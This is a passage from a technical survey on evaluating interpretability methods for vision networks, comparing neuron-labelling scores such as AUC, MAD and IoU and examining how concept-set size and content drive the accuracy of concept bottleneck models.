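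The same figures help explain a gap between two versions of the method. The version that uses ImageNet's human labels instead of SigLIP's estimates, with the class names and their broader categories as candidates, scored 0.2924, which is 0.085 below the SigLIP version with the 8,438 concepts. Limiting the SigLIP version to the class names narrows the gap by 0.039, so the longer list seems to account for a little under half of it. Part of the rest probably comes from using related models to write and test the labels. When Oikarinen and Weng tested the labels with a CLIP model instead, the gap between the two versions shrank to 0.042.

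CLIP-Dissect scored 0.1871 on this test, well below linear explanations using any of the three lists. But CLIP-Dissect gives each unit one concept, while a linear explanation can combine up to ten, so even with identical lists, linear explanations have far more possible labels.

Zaigrajew and colleagues reran their method, LINE, on 50 units per network with a random 20% and then a random 10% of the 1,000 ImageNet class names from which it picks its ten starting concepts. They report AUC and the mean activation difference (MAD). AUC is the probability that a generated picture of the label activates the unit more than an ordinary photograph does. MAD is the unit's mean activation on the generated pictures minus its mean on ordinary photographs, with the result divided by the standard deviation of its activations on the photographs.

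| Network and training data | AUC with 100% / 20% / 10% of names | MAD with 100% / 20% / 10% of names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.97 / 0.96 / 0.94 | 4.72 / 3.74 / 3.26 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.95 / 0.89 / 0.90 | 4.12 / 3.13 / 2.80 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.97 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 5.63 / 4.21 / 3.74 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.92 / 0.91 / 0.88 | 4.19 / 3.06 / 2.93 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.95 / 0.90 / 0.89 | 2.03 / 1.64 / 1.61 |
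| DINOv3, its own dataset | 0.93 / 0.89 / 0.87 | 2.01 / 1.71 / 1.50 |

With a tenth of the names, MAD falls by between 21% and 34%. On the ImageNet ResNet-50 it drops by 1.89, which is more than LINE's lead of 1.72 over CLIP-Dissect on the same network in the main experiment. Zaigrajew and colleagues call the effect small because AUC falls by at most 0.06, but AUC can't show such a difference well because it is already close to its maximum of 1.

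The language model compensated for some of the missing names. It supplied the final label for up to 58% of units with the shortened lists, compared with about a quarter in the main experiment. The shortened-list experiment therefore tests how much LINE depends on its starting list, but it doesn't show how a method with a fixed list would perform with names missing.

A further variant goes some way towards that by skipping the language model and keeping the best of the ten starting names. Averaged over all six networks, AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.90 and MAD from 3.71 to 3.01. On the simulation test, though, the variant did almost as well as full LINE. It beat full LINE on three networks, none of them trained on the scene dataset Places365, and did worse on both Places365 networks. That makes sense if object names from ImageNet are often good enough for a network trained on objects but incomplete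 for one trained on scenes.

Combining concepts quickly enlarges the set of possible labels. INVERT can form about 166 million groups of three from 1,000 names, before counting the choices of "and", "or" and "not". Allowing three concepts per label instead of one raised its AUC from 0.82 to 0.88. Accidental matches are unlikely to explain that gain, since the test generates new pictures for each label. The gain suggests that a fair comparison has to fix label length as well as the list of base concepts.

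### CLIP-Dissect against Network Dissection and MILAN

The final layer of a classifier has one unit per class, so its correct labels are known. Oikarinen and Weng used this to compare CLIP-Dissect with Network Dissection and with MILAN, which writes its descriptions freely. They measured how close each label was to the class name using a model that turns sentences into vectors, where identical text scores 1. Broden is the dataset of outlined concepts that Network Dissection relies on. For an ImageNet ResNet-50, the results included:

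| Method | Probe images | Concept set | Similarity to class name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network Dissection | Broden | Broden | 0.2952 |
| MILAN | ImageNet | None | 0.2788 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | Broden | 0.4201 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 3,000 words | 0.4161 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 10,000 words | 0.4696 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | 20,000 words | 0.5257 |
| CLIP-Dissect | ImageNet | ImageNet class names | 0.9746 |
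| CLIP-Dissect | Broden | 20,000 words | 0.3945 |

CLIP-Dissect beats both baselines in every row. However, its score more than doubles when the candidate words change from Broden's concepts to the class names, which is a much bigger difference than any between methods using similar lists. Coverage is complete with the class names because they always include the right answer.

With its default 20,000 words, CLIP-Dissect leads Network Dissection by 0.23. Giving it Broden's concepts instead reduces the lead to 0.12. The two methods still use different images, which seems to matter too, since switching CLIP-Dissect from ImageNet to Broden images lowered its score by 0.13 (last row). If the two effects added up, CLIP-Dissect would score about 0.29 with Broden's images and concepts, almost the same as Network Dissection. Such effects often don't add up, so this estimate is only a reason to test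 that combination directly.

Oikarinen and Weng ran that test on a different network, a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. Both methods used Broden for images and concepts, and the test covered the 267 of 365 units whose class name appears in Broden. CLIP-Dissect labelled 58.05% of them correctly and Network Dissection 43.82%. This is better evidence for CLIP-Dissect than anything in the larger table, especially since Network Dissection could use Broden's human annotations and CLIP-Dissect could not. But the test covers only one network, and only classes that have a Broden label.

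### When the probe images change

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, ran Network Dissection twice on one ResNet-18 trained on Places365, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal. These are two parts of Broden, each with its own images and annotations. For 123 units, both runs found a label above the usual threshold. The two labels were very different for 69 of these units according to the appendix, which lists every unit, but the main text gives the number as 60. One unit was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

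A unit could respond to both horses and pool tables, but when Ramaswamy and colleagues checked, only 7 of the 69 units passed the threshold for both of their labels. So the labels disagree mostly because the datasets differ, both in the concepts they offer and in what their images show. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's, and Pascal's bedroom images often show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible. Because the concepts and images both changed, we can't tell from this experiment how many labels would have changed if only the images had.

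The same word may mean different things in two datasets. For 32 concepts found in both datasets, Ramaswamy and colleagues learned one concept activation vector from each dataset. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC above 0.85. Yet the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1, which means they were nearly perpendicular. Two methods could therefore have the same words in their concept sets and still detect different things.

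They advise using probe images that resemble the network's training data. To check the resemblance, they retrained the network's final layer on the probe images to reproduce the network's own predictions. The retrained layer matched those predictions for 75.7% of ADE20k images and 63.7% of Pascal images, so ADE20k seems the better choice for this network, though neither dataset resembles the training data very closely.

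CLIP-Dissect's results also support this. With ImageNet's class names as candidates, it labelled 95.0% of final-layer units correctly using ImageNet images, 70.5% using Broden and 46.2% using CIFAR-100. The last figure is surprisingly high given that CIFAR-100 contains no birds or dogs. CLIP-Dissect still gave the correct species to 22 of 59 bird units by using CIFAR-100 pictures of other things, such as dolphins. Network Dissection could not do this, because a concept absent from the images has zero overlap with every unit.

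### Testing a label by generating pictures of it

Class names provide correct answers only for units in the final layer. Hidden units need a test that accepts any text and doesn't require a correct answer. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses an image generator to make pictures from the label, runs the network on them, and compares the unit's activations with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs, using the AUC and MAD scores described above. It can score a word from Broden, a formula from INVERT or a sentence from MILAN in the same way.

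Kopf and colleagues checked the test on output units, where they knew the correct label. On a ResNet-18, correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 and random class names had 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The corresponding MAD scores were 6.46 and -0.11. The generated pictures activated the units slightly more than real photographs of the same class did, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. Close-up prompts worked well for objects, while plainer prompts such as "photo of" worked better for scenes.

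These checks show that CoSy can separate a right answer from a random one. In practice, researchers usually need it to choose between two reasonable labels, which is harder. CoSy's scores also depend on its image generator. LINE searches for labels using Stable Diffusion XL, the same generator that CoSy uses for testing, which could give LINE an advantage. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, FLUX, its average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93 and its MAD from 3.71 to 3.41. The best competing method scored 0.84 and 2.74, so the shared generator explains only a small part of LINE's lead. If the generator can't draw a concept, the label fails even if it is right. This is most likely for abstract labels and in specialised fields such as medical imaging.

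CoSy scores the label that a method returns without adjusting for the list of candidate words it came from, so its ranking of methods partly reflects the choice of lists. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that CoSy's benchmark had added ImageNet and Places365 class names to the default lists of CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, which improved both methods' scores. They removed these additions for their own comparison. Both decisions are defensible. Adding the names measures how well the methods can do with suitable vocabulary, while using the default lists measures what a user gets without changing anything.

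### Labels that are too general or too specific

CoSy also has trouble with labels that are correct but too narrow. If a unit responds to all pets, generated pictures of dogs will activate it strongly, and "dog" may score as well as "pet". Oikarinen, Yan and Weng use a pet unit to show how common scores handle this problem. Their probe dataset has six images. The unit is active on two dogs and a cat, but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Recall here means the share of the unit's active images that show the concept, which is different from concept recall. Precision is the share of the concept's images on which the unit is active. IoU is the number of images that show the concept and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either.

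| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't tell "pet" from "animal", and precision can't tell "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Only IoU picks out the right answer.

The choice of score affects comparisons between concept sets. If a list contains "dog" and "animal" but not "pet", "animal" would score highest on recall, while "dog" would score highest on precision and IoU. A list of broad everyday words therefore has an advantage on recall, and a list of fine-grained class names has an advantage on precision. Researchers could reverse the ranking of two methods by changing the score, without changing either method's labels.

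Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two general tests and applied them to 18 scores in a framework they call NeuronEval. The missing labels test removes the correct concept's label from a random half of the images that show it, which imitates a concept that is too specific. The extra labels test adds labels to imitate a concept that is too general. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score and AUPRC (the area under a curve of precision against recall) passed both tests, but recall, AUC and MAD did not.

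AUC can stay high despite a large labeling error. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a concept, and a unit is more active on all 100 than on any other image. The AUC is 1. If the label is then removed from 50 of the 100, those 50 count as images without the concept. They make up only half a percent of that group, so AUC falls only to 0.9975. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 if the unit counts as active on exactly the original 100. Most concepts are rare, and for rare concepts AUC barely changes when half of the labels are missing.

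Oikarinen and colleagues present passing the tests as a minimum requirement, so a score that passes can still be unreliable in other ways. The tests check the score's formula, not the source of the judgments about which images show a concept. For correlation, that source is often a vision-language model, and its details can affect the score a lot. In *Linear Explanations*, CLIP-Dissect's labels for the last hidden layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 had an average correlation of 0.187. Zaigrajew and colleagues tested the same method on the same kind of network and layer, with the same SigLIP model, and got about 0.033. They sampled 100 units instead of testing all of them, and may have converted SigLIP's output differently. Scores from separate papers therefore can't be ranked together, even when the test has the same name.

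The ranking of methods within a single paper can also depend on which score is used. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared four methods, and LINE came first on both average AUC and correlation. Describe-and-Dissect, which has one model describe the active parts of images and another summarise the descriptions, had the lowest average AUC but the second-highest correlation, well ahead of CLIP-Dissect and INVERT.

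### What human raters can judge

Human raters can score labels without an image generator or a vision-language model. In the usual study, people look at the images that most activate a unit and say whether the label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this procedure measures recall, so it also fails to penalize labels that are too general. A rater who sees a dog, a cat and another dog will agree that "animal" fits all three. To catch this error, the study would also have to show raters images that don't activate the unit.

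Raters also make mistakes, and they miss a larger share of the concepts present when the list is longer. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed 100 online participants photographs with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and asked which were present. Participants found 71.7% of the concepts present with a list of 8, 61.0% with 16 and 56.8% with 32, even though the median time per image rose from 17 to 46 seconds. Individual results varied widely, with standard deviations between 25 and 29 percentage points.

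The study mainly tested how long an explanation can be before people struggle with it, and 82% of participants preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts over 4 or 64. The recognition figures also matter for collecting ground truth from raters. If the raters for one method check images against 8 concepts and those for another check against 32, the second group will probably miss more of the concepts that are present. The method with the longer list could then lose credit for concepts it detected correctly. Giving every rater the same number of concepts per image, regardless of method, would avoid this.

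## Bottleneck classifiers: accuracy and the number of concepts

Researchers can measure a CBM's task accuracy without human raters or ground-truth concepts. *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most papers judge their CBMs on this accuracy alone. But accuracy can rise with the number of concepts even when the concepts have nothing to do with the images, so it is weaker evidence of a concept set's quality than it seems.

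### Why more concepts can help whatever they mean

Let $f(x)$ be the $d$ features that a network computes for an image $x$. In the label-free CBM and many later models, each concept score is a weighted sum of these features, so a matrix $W_C$ with one row per concept produces all the scores. A second matrix $W_F$, with one row per class, turns the concept scores into class scores:

$$W_F\,(W_C f(x)) = (W_F W_C)\,f(x) = W f(x).$$

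The two matrices multiply into one, so an ordinary linear classifier on the same features could compute the same thing. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) calls this the linearity problem.

Suppose a network has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the best score for "crow" is $3x_1 - x_2$. The CBM has two concepts, with scores $c_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $c_2 = x_1 - x_2$. Its final layer can recover the crow score exactly as $c_1 + 2c_2$, whether the concepts are called "black wing" and "hooked beak" or "magistrate" and "emperors".

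With $d$ or more independent concept directions, the final layer can reproduce any linear classifier on the features. With fewer, some information is lost. If the directions are random, $k$ of them preserve on average a share $k/d$ of the squared length of any given direction in the feature space. In 2025, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues tabulated how many concepts four methods use on CUB, in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* For a ResNet-18, which has 512 features, random directions in those numbers would preserve:

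| Concepts used on CUB | Share preserved by as many random directions |
| --- | --- |
| 112 | 22% |
| 370 | 72% |
| 723 | 100% |
| At least 2,000 | 100% |

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) repeats a warning from two earlier papers that a large enough concept layer supports an accurate classifier even if its weights are random and untrained. Real concept directions are not random, and a classifier can lose much of its input and still work. Even so, the methods with 723 or more concepts have enough of them to pass on all the network's information about the birds, while a method with the 112 expert attributes does not.

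Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, in *A Theoretical design of Concept Sets* (2024), work out when a smaller set is better. They compare a linear model on $k$ concepts with a linear baseline on all $d$ features, after both have seen $n$ examples. Under their assumptions, the expected squared error of the concept model is

$$R_C = \left(1 - \frac{n(d-k)}{(d+2)(d-1)}\right) R_b + n\left(\frac{1}{d} + \frac{d-n}{(d+2)(d-1)}\right)\varepsilon,$$

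where $R_b$ is the baseline's error and $\varepsilon$ is the squared length of the part of the true classifier that the concepts cannot express. With 512 features and 100 examples, a set of 112 concepts gives $0.85R_b + 0.35\varepsilon$, and a set of 370 gives $0.95R_b + 0.35\varepsilon$. The smaller set therefore wins if it leaves out nothing important. As the number of examples grows, the omission matters more, until at $n = d$ the baseline makes no errors and the concept model's error is simply $\varepsilon$.

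The theorem assumes that labels are noiseless and that features vary equally in every direction, which isn't true of real features. It is still useful here because $\varepsilon$ depends only on which directions the concepts span. Two sets that span the same directions have the same $\varepsilon$, even if one consists of bird parts and the other of legal terms.

*Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) adds concepts one at a time so that combinations of their text embeddings reconstruct CLIP's image features as closely as possible, and it skips any concept whose embedding is a linear combination of those already chosen. Over 11 datasets, its concept bottleneck model averaged 86.97% accuracy, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier on the unrestricted features and 85.72% for LaBo. The model limits how many concepts can describe each image, so it doesn't use the full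 capacity of the set. But a set selected to preserve the features should still give accuracy close to that of the features themselves, so we can't tell from the small gap whether the concept names fit.

### Roman law and random strings

Tapli and colleagues tested the linearity problem by giving CBMs concepts that could not describe the images. They took nouns, verbs and adjectives from the Wikipedia article on Roman law, including "magistrate", "emperors" and "mancipatio". They also generated 2,500 random strings of lowercase letters, such as "gsankm". For comparison, they used the sensible concepts GPT-3 had written for the label-free CBM.

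Replacing the GPT-3 concepts with random strings made almost no difference to the accuracy of linear CBMs on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes or on Places365. On the ImageNet photographs, linear CBMs scored over 85% with the random strings and with the Roman law terms, while an unrestricted linear classifier on the same ResNet-50 features scored 91.30%. One of the CBMs explained its prediction with "jurisprudentes", "fifth", "record", "links" and "handle".

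Their remedy is to put a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, between two layers of the part of the model that computes concept scores. With this change, the choice of concepts affected accuracy. Random strings lowered it by roughly 25 points on the 100 ImageNet classes, and results varied more between runs. The ReLU also lowered accuracy with sensible concepts, from 87.96% to 82.27% in an ablation. Training the final layer to imitate an unrestricted classifier brought it back up to about 85.5%.

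We doubt that this solves the problem. A drop of 25 points from 85.5% leaves accuracy at about 60%, where guessing would give 1%, so a lot of class information still gets through concepts with meaningless names. After the ReLU, the last matrix of the concept encoder and the final classifier still multiply into one, which makes the whole model a small ordinary network. Tapli and colleagues say that their improved models need further checks for class information hidden in the concept scores.

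They also recommend that every CBM paper compare relevant with irrelevant concept sets. This seems right, and it is easy to do for methods that take their concepts as text. If a CBM scores 75% with its own concepts and 74% with the same number of random strings, its accuracy is no evidence that the concepts are good.

### Measuring how well a set suits a dataset

The random-string test requires training a model for every concept set. Tapli and colleagues propose a measure that needs no training, based on the idea that a relevant set should contain a few concepts that match each image strongly, while the concepts in an irrelevant set should all match about equally weakly.

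A vision-language model first scores how well each concept matches image $i$. After standardising the scores with their mean and standard deviation over the training data, they keep the 100 highest for that image and convert them into shares that add up to 1:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(c_{ij})}{\sum_{m}\exp(c_{im})}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_{j} p_{ij}\log p_{ij}.$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the standardised score of concept $j$, and $H_i$ is the entropy, which is low when a few concepts account for most of the total. The measure for the dataset is the average of $H_i$ over all images. A second version averages the concept scores within each class before calculating the entropy, so that it reflects what distinguishes classes and not just what appears in the images.

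The highest possible entropy for 100 concepts is $\log 100 \approx 4.61$. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives a more intuitive figure, the number of equally strong concepts that would give the same entropy. The table shows the entropy, with this number in brackets, using the vision-language model SAIL. The relevant concepts for CUB are the dataset's own attributes.

| Concept set | 100 ImageNet classes | CUB | Places365 |
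| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant | 3.660 (39) | 4.305 (74) | 3.077 (22) |
| Roman law | 4.504 (90) | 4.491 (89) | 4.505 (90) |
| Random strings | 4.565 (96) | 4.553 (95) | 4.566 (96) |

The relevant sets stand out clearly on the ImageNet classes and Places365, but less so on CUB. This result depends heavily on SAIL. The supplement to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* repeats the calculation with other vision-language models and describes the separation between relevant and irrelevant concepts as consistent, but its figures don't support that. With CLIP, the relevant set and the Roman law terms are practically tied on the ImageNet classes (4.479 and 4.480), and on CUB the Roman law terms do slightly better than the bird attributes (4.422 against 4.456). This is a serious limitation because many CBMs take their concept scores from CLIP.

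The supplement also tests whether the measure can help remove irrelevant concepts from a set made up of 75% CUB attributes and 25% random words. Of the concepts removed using the entropy, 17.9% were random words, compared with 13.7% of those removed at random. But random removal should pick random words about 25% of the time, so both figures are lower than expected and hard to interpret.

Even a reliable version of the measure could not detect missing concepts. For example, a set of colour terms might match every bird clearly and still lack the beak shapes needed to tell two species apart.

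### What happens when only the set changes

Roman law is an extreme case. In practice, researchers choose between sets that are all somewhat plausible, and this choice also affects accuracy.

*CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) presents a CBM that makes such comparisons easy. The method trains a small network to translate an existing image classifier's features into the vector space of a text encoder, using only the classifier's own predictions as the target. An image's score for each concept is the similarity between its translated features and the concept's embedding. The weight of a concept for a class is the similarity between their two texts, so the final layer needs no training, and a new concept set needs only a pass through the text encoder.

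They compared the 20,000 most common English words with a set written by a language model. ImageNet accuracy in percent was:

| Network | Without a bottleneck | Common words | Written by a language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swinv2-Base | 83.72 | 82.60 | 80.34 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 83.88 | 82.80 | 80.24 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 87.34 | 86.40 | 84.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.70 | 79.30 | 76.37 |

The common words win by between 2.3 and 2.9 points on every network. Sammani and colleagues attribute this to false associations in the sets that language models write. The number of concepts is another possible reason, since the label-free CBM's set for ImageNet had only 4,505. Their formula suggests how size could matter. If $\tilde f$ is the translated image, $C$ holds one concept embedding per row and $U$ one class embedding per row, the class scores are

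$$\tilde f\, C^{T} C\, U^{T}.$$

The concepts affect the result only through $C^TC$, which is a 384 × 384 matrix regardless of the number of concepts. If this matrix is a multiple of the identity, the CBM makes exactly the same predictions as the translated classifier without a bottleneck. A large set of concept directions spread evenly through the space gives a matrix close to a multiple of the identity, whatever words the directions stand for.

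The more accurate set also gave some worse explanations. With the common words, the classifier linked the bird called a drake to "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the text encoder associated "drake" more strongly with the musician than with the bird. It linked the African grey, a parrot, to "Ethiopian" and "purple". Sammani and colleagues estimate that such mistakes contribute only about 0.01% of the prediction score, but they say the problem is considerably less severe with the label-free CBM's concepts, which gave lower accuracy.

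Sammani and colleagues state that all methods in their main comparison, including the earlier ones, use the common words. With a ResNet-50, their method reached 73.9% on ImageNet, against 72.9% for the best earlier method. With a ViT-B/16, it reached 79.3% against 79.5%. These gaps are smaller than the effect of changing the concept set, so the comparison would be hard to interpret if each method had used its own set. The networks still differ, because the earlier methods used CLIP's versions and theirs used versions trained on ImageNet.

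Shi and colleagues separated the number of concepts from their content more carefully. Their model, MM-CBM, computes concept scores for the image and for each class name, multiplies the two scores for each concept and adds up the five largest products. They retrained it on subsets of its concepts, chosen either at random or by how strongly the concepts responded to the class names in the full model. Accuracy on CUB, in percent, was:

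| Concepts | Highest-ranked | Random subset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 38.62 | 10.92 |
| 100 | 48.08 | 24.25 |
| 200 | 60.16 | 65.54 |
| 300 | 70.74 | 72.44 |
| 370 (all) | 76.46 | 76.46 |

With 50 concepts, the classifier is almost 28 points more accurate using the highest-ranked concepts than using a random subset. With 200 or more, it is more accurate using random subsets. This may be related to how many images the concepts apply to. With 50 concepts, 44.80% of the images were labelled with at least one of the highest-ranked concepts, compared with 22.59% for the random ones. With 300, the random subset covered more images, 94.15% compared with 88.64%.

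The number of concepts has an even larger effect. Accuracy with random subsets rose by more than 60 points between 50 and 300 concepts, with the same method, network and source of concepts. On ImageNet, it rose from 64.69% with 500 random concepts to 80.01% with 2,000, and the full set of 4,751 added less than two points. A comparison between a method with 100 concepts and one with 300 could therefore mostly reflect the difference in the number of concepts, particularly on a dataset of similar-looking species.

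Researchers can't always equalise concept sets by deleting concepts from a trained model. On CUB, cutting the full model down to its 100 highest-ranked concepts gave 18.76% accuracy without retraining, compared with 48.08% after retraining.

A language model can also write a different concept set each time someone runs the same prompts. Shi and colleagues ran their entire procedure for generating CIFAR-100 concepts five times with the same prompts and model. For each pair of runs, they matched concepts with similar meanings and divided the number of matches by the number of distinct concepts across both lists. The average was 0.48. If each list had 100 concepts, about 65 of them would have a match in the other list. Retraining the same CBM on each of the five lists would show how much its accuracy varies for this reason alone, and a lead smaller than that variation would be weak evidence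 that one method is better.

### Limiting how many concepts each class can use

The usual response to these problems is to compare models that use equal numbers of concepts. In 2024, Srivastava, Yan and Weng proposed such a limit along with their model VLG-CBM. The number of effective concepts, or NEC, is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight per class. For a final layer $W_F$ with $L$ classes and $k$ concepts,

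$$\mathrm{NEC}(W_F) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\{(W_F)_{ij} \neq 0\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the weight is not zero and 0 if it is. Suppose a classifier for three birds uses two concepts for crows, five for gulls and eight for herons. Its NEC is $(2+5+8)/3 = 5$, whether the concept set contains 15 concepts or 2,000.

A low NEC makes it harder for information to pass through concepts with meaningless names. Five random directions in a space of 512 features preserve only about 1% of a weight vector's squared length, so a class's original weights can no longer be rebuilt from arbitrary concepts. A low NEC also keeps explanations short enough to read.

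The effect on published methods is large. The table below shows accuracy averaged over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CUB and ImageNet. The first column comes from experiments by Zhao and colleagues, who did not hold the methods to a common NEC, and the second from Shi and colleagues, who set NEC to 5. LM4CV is a CBM from 2023 whose concepts also come from a language model.

| Method | No common limit | NEC of 5 |
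| --- | --- | --- |
| LaBo | 73.6% | 47.4% |
| VLG-CBM | 72.9% | 68.6% |
| LM4CV | 70.6% | 18.9% |
| Label-free CBM | 70.6% | 56.2% |

Both teams used CLIP's ResNet-50, but other details of their experiments may differ, so the drops are approximate. Without a limit on the number of concepts, the four methods are within about three points of each other and LaBo leads. With five concepts per class, they are up to 50 points apart and VLG-CBM leads clearly. LM4CV's accuracy on CUB falls from 65.6% to 3.63%, so most of it must have come from adding up small contributions from many concepts, which a short explanation could not show.

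Shi and colleagues report an average of 71.08% for MM-CBM at the same setting, 2.48 points above VLG-CBM. The comparison is uneven because MM-CBM picks the five largest products separately for every image and class. It might recognise one gull by its beak and another by its wings, and use dozens of different concepts for gulls across the test set. A CBM with fixed weights and a NEC of 5 uses about five concepts per class for all images. MM-CBM's lead also comes entirely from ImageNet, where it scores 70.49% against 59.74%. On CUB, VLG-CBM is ahead by about 1.6 points. The concept sets were also unmatched, because the baselines kept their own concept sources.

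NEC doesn't limit how many concepts a model can choose from. MM-CBM adds up five products per prediction regardless of how many concepts it has, but its accuracy on CUB rose from 10.92% to 76.46% as the set grew from 50 random concepts to 370. A larger set offers more chances to find five useful concepts for each class, though some may fit only by accident, as with neuron labels.

### Penalising the size of the whole set

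Zhao and colleagues object that NEC requires changes to training and extra tuning. Their alternative, Concept-Efficient Accuracy (CEA), needs only a finished model's accuracy and the number of concepts $m$ that it uses:

$$\mathrm{CEA} = \frac{\mathrm{ACC}}{(\log_b m)^{\beta}}, \qquad b = \lceil \log_2 L \rceil.$$

The base $b$ is the smallest number of yes-or-no concepts that could distinguish $L$ classes. For CUB's 200 classes, $b = 8$, because seven such concepts give only 128 combinations and eight give 256. The exponent $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and Zhao and colleagues use 0.25. A model with perfect accuracy and exactly $b$ concepts scores 1.

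For a model with 70% accuracy on CUB, the four set sizes that Debole and colleagues list would give these scores, taking the last as exactly 2,000:

| Concepts | CEA at 70% accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 112 | 57.0% |
| 370 | 53.9% |
| 723 | 52.5% |
| 2,000 | 50.6% |

A model with 2,000 concepts would need about 79% accuracy to match one that reached 70% with 112. This trade-off depends on $\beta$, whose value the theory does not fix. The minimum of eight concepts also applies only to yes-or-no answers. Most CBMs use continuous scores, and one such score could in principle separate all 200 classes.

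Zhao and colleagues tested nine methods on 11 datasets. DN-CBM, from *Discover-then-Name*, had the second-highest average accuracy, 77.3%, but used 8,192 concepts and came sixth on CEA. Res-CBM, which adds concepts to its set gradually, came eighth on accuracy with 71.8% and third on CEA, using an average of 291 concepts. Zhao and colleagues' own model, PS-CBM, came first on both accuracy and CEA, with 78.3% accuracy and 545 concepts. It merges concepts that respond to nearly the same images, so it is well suited to CEA, which rewards small sets.

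CEA and NEC can disagree because CEA takes into account the size of the whole concept set, while NEC measures how many concepts each class uses. LM4CV came fourth on CEA with an average of 873 concepts, but it almost stopped working on CUB when each class could use only five. Even with a small set, explanations can be too long to read if every class uses most of the concepts, and a model with a NEC of 5 can have thousands of concepts in its set.

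### What equal counts leave open

Concept sets of the same size can give very different accuracy. The ranked and random subsets of CUB concepts were almost 28 points apart at 50 concepts each, although their sizes would count as identical under NEC and CEA. Matching the number of concepts is a reasonable first step when methods can't share a list, but a difference in accuracy could still come from the choice of concepts.

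Accuracy also depends on how the training images are scored for each concept. Tapli and colleagues kept the ResNet-50 features fixed and changed the vision-language model that supplies these scores. Accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes ranged from 85.56% with SAIL to 90.12% with SigLIP. PS-CBM shows a similar effect with the threshold that decides which images count as showing a concept. Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 increased average accuracy from 76.20% to 78.35%, while the average number of concepts only changed from 548 to 545.

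Two models can have the same concept set and nearly the same accuracy but use the concepts very differently. To label ImageNet's training images, Shi and colleagues used an object detector to look only for the concepts listed for each image's class. One version of MM-CBM treated every other concept as absent, while another ignored those concepts during training. Both had 4,751 concepts, and their accuracies were 81.91% and 81.44%. When Shi and colleagues removed the concepts outside each image's list, accuracy rose to 86.46% in the first version and fell to 80.86% in the second. This is only a diagnostic, since choosing the right list requires knowing the image's class. But it shows that the concepts outside the list were hurting the first model and slightly helping the second, a difference not visible in the original accuracies.

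The first version was also trained on many wrong labels. People checked a sample of concepts that were highly active but not on the image's list, and judged 72.9% of them to be present. A model trained to treat such concepts as absent may learn scores that reflect the class more than the image.

Checking whether each score measures the concept it is named after therefore requires a separate test. Shi and colleagues raised the scores of the concepts labelled as present in each image. Accuracy on CUB rose from 76.46% to 83.16%, but when they shuffled which concepts the labels referred to, it fell to 53.54%. The model's accuracy clearly depends on which name goes with which score. However, the labels again came from the list for the correct class, so raising those scores also gave the model a strong hint about the answer.

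Their other test avoids this problem. For each of 60 randomly chosen CUB concepts, they gave GPT-4o the concept's name and two groups of photographs, one that activated the concept most strongly and one chosen at random. Without being told which was which, GPT-4o identified the right group for 46 of the 60 concepts, compared with about 30 expected from guessing. Most of the names therefore seem to carry some meaning, but for the other 14 GPT-4o chose the random photographs as the better match. An explanation that lists five concepts could easily include one of those 14.

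## Running every method on the same concept set

Two methods can use the same number of concepts but very different ones. Giving both the same list removes that difference. Sammani and colleagues did this in their main comparison, where they ran every method on common English words. But methods also differ in the network they start from, the labels they learn from and how carefully they were tuned, so a fair test has to control for these too.

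### What to fix and what to retune

A matched comparison can follow five steps:

1. Choose the concept set before running any method, and publish it with its source.
2. Give every method the same network and training images, and score them all on the same test images against the same annotations.
3. Turn off any filter that removes concepts, or count the removed concepts as misses.
4. Retune each method on the shared set, with the same number of attempts and the same target.
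5. Repeat the comparison on several sets, and report how much the gap between the methods varies.

Choosing the concept set in advance prevents a form of tuning that is easy to overlook. If a team tries five sets and reports the one on which its own method does best, it has fitted the set to its method, even though every method runs on that same set.

Retuning matters because settings that suit one concept list may not suit another. A penalty that keeps explanations short with 4,505 concepts may remove useful concepts when there are only 112. Jeon and colleagues chose their baselines' settings by validation accuracy alone, but also considered explanation quality when tuning their own locality-aware CBM. Because they then scored the explanations, this gave their model an advantage of unknown size. The concept sets were also only partly matched, because the label-free CBM kept its filter, which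 discarded some of the shared list.

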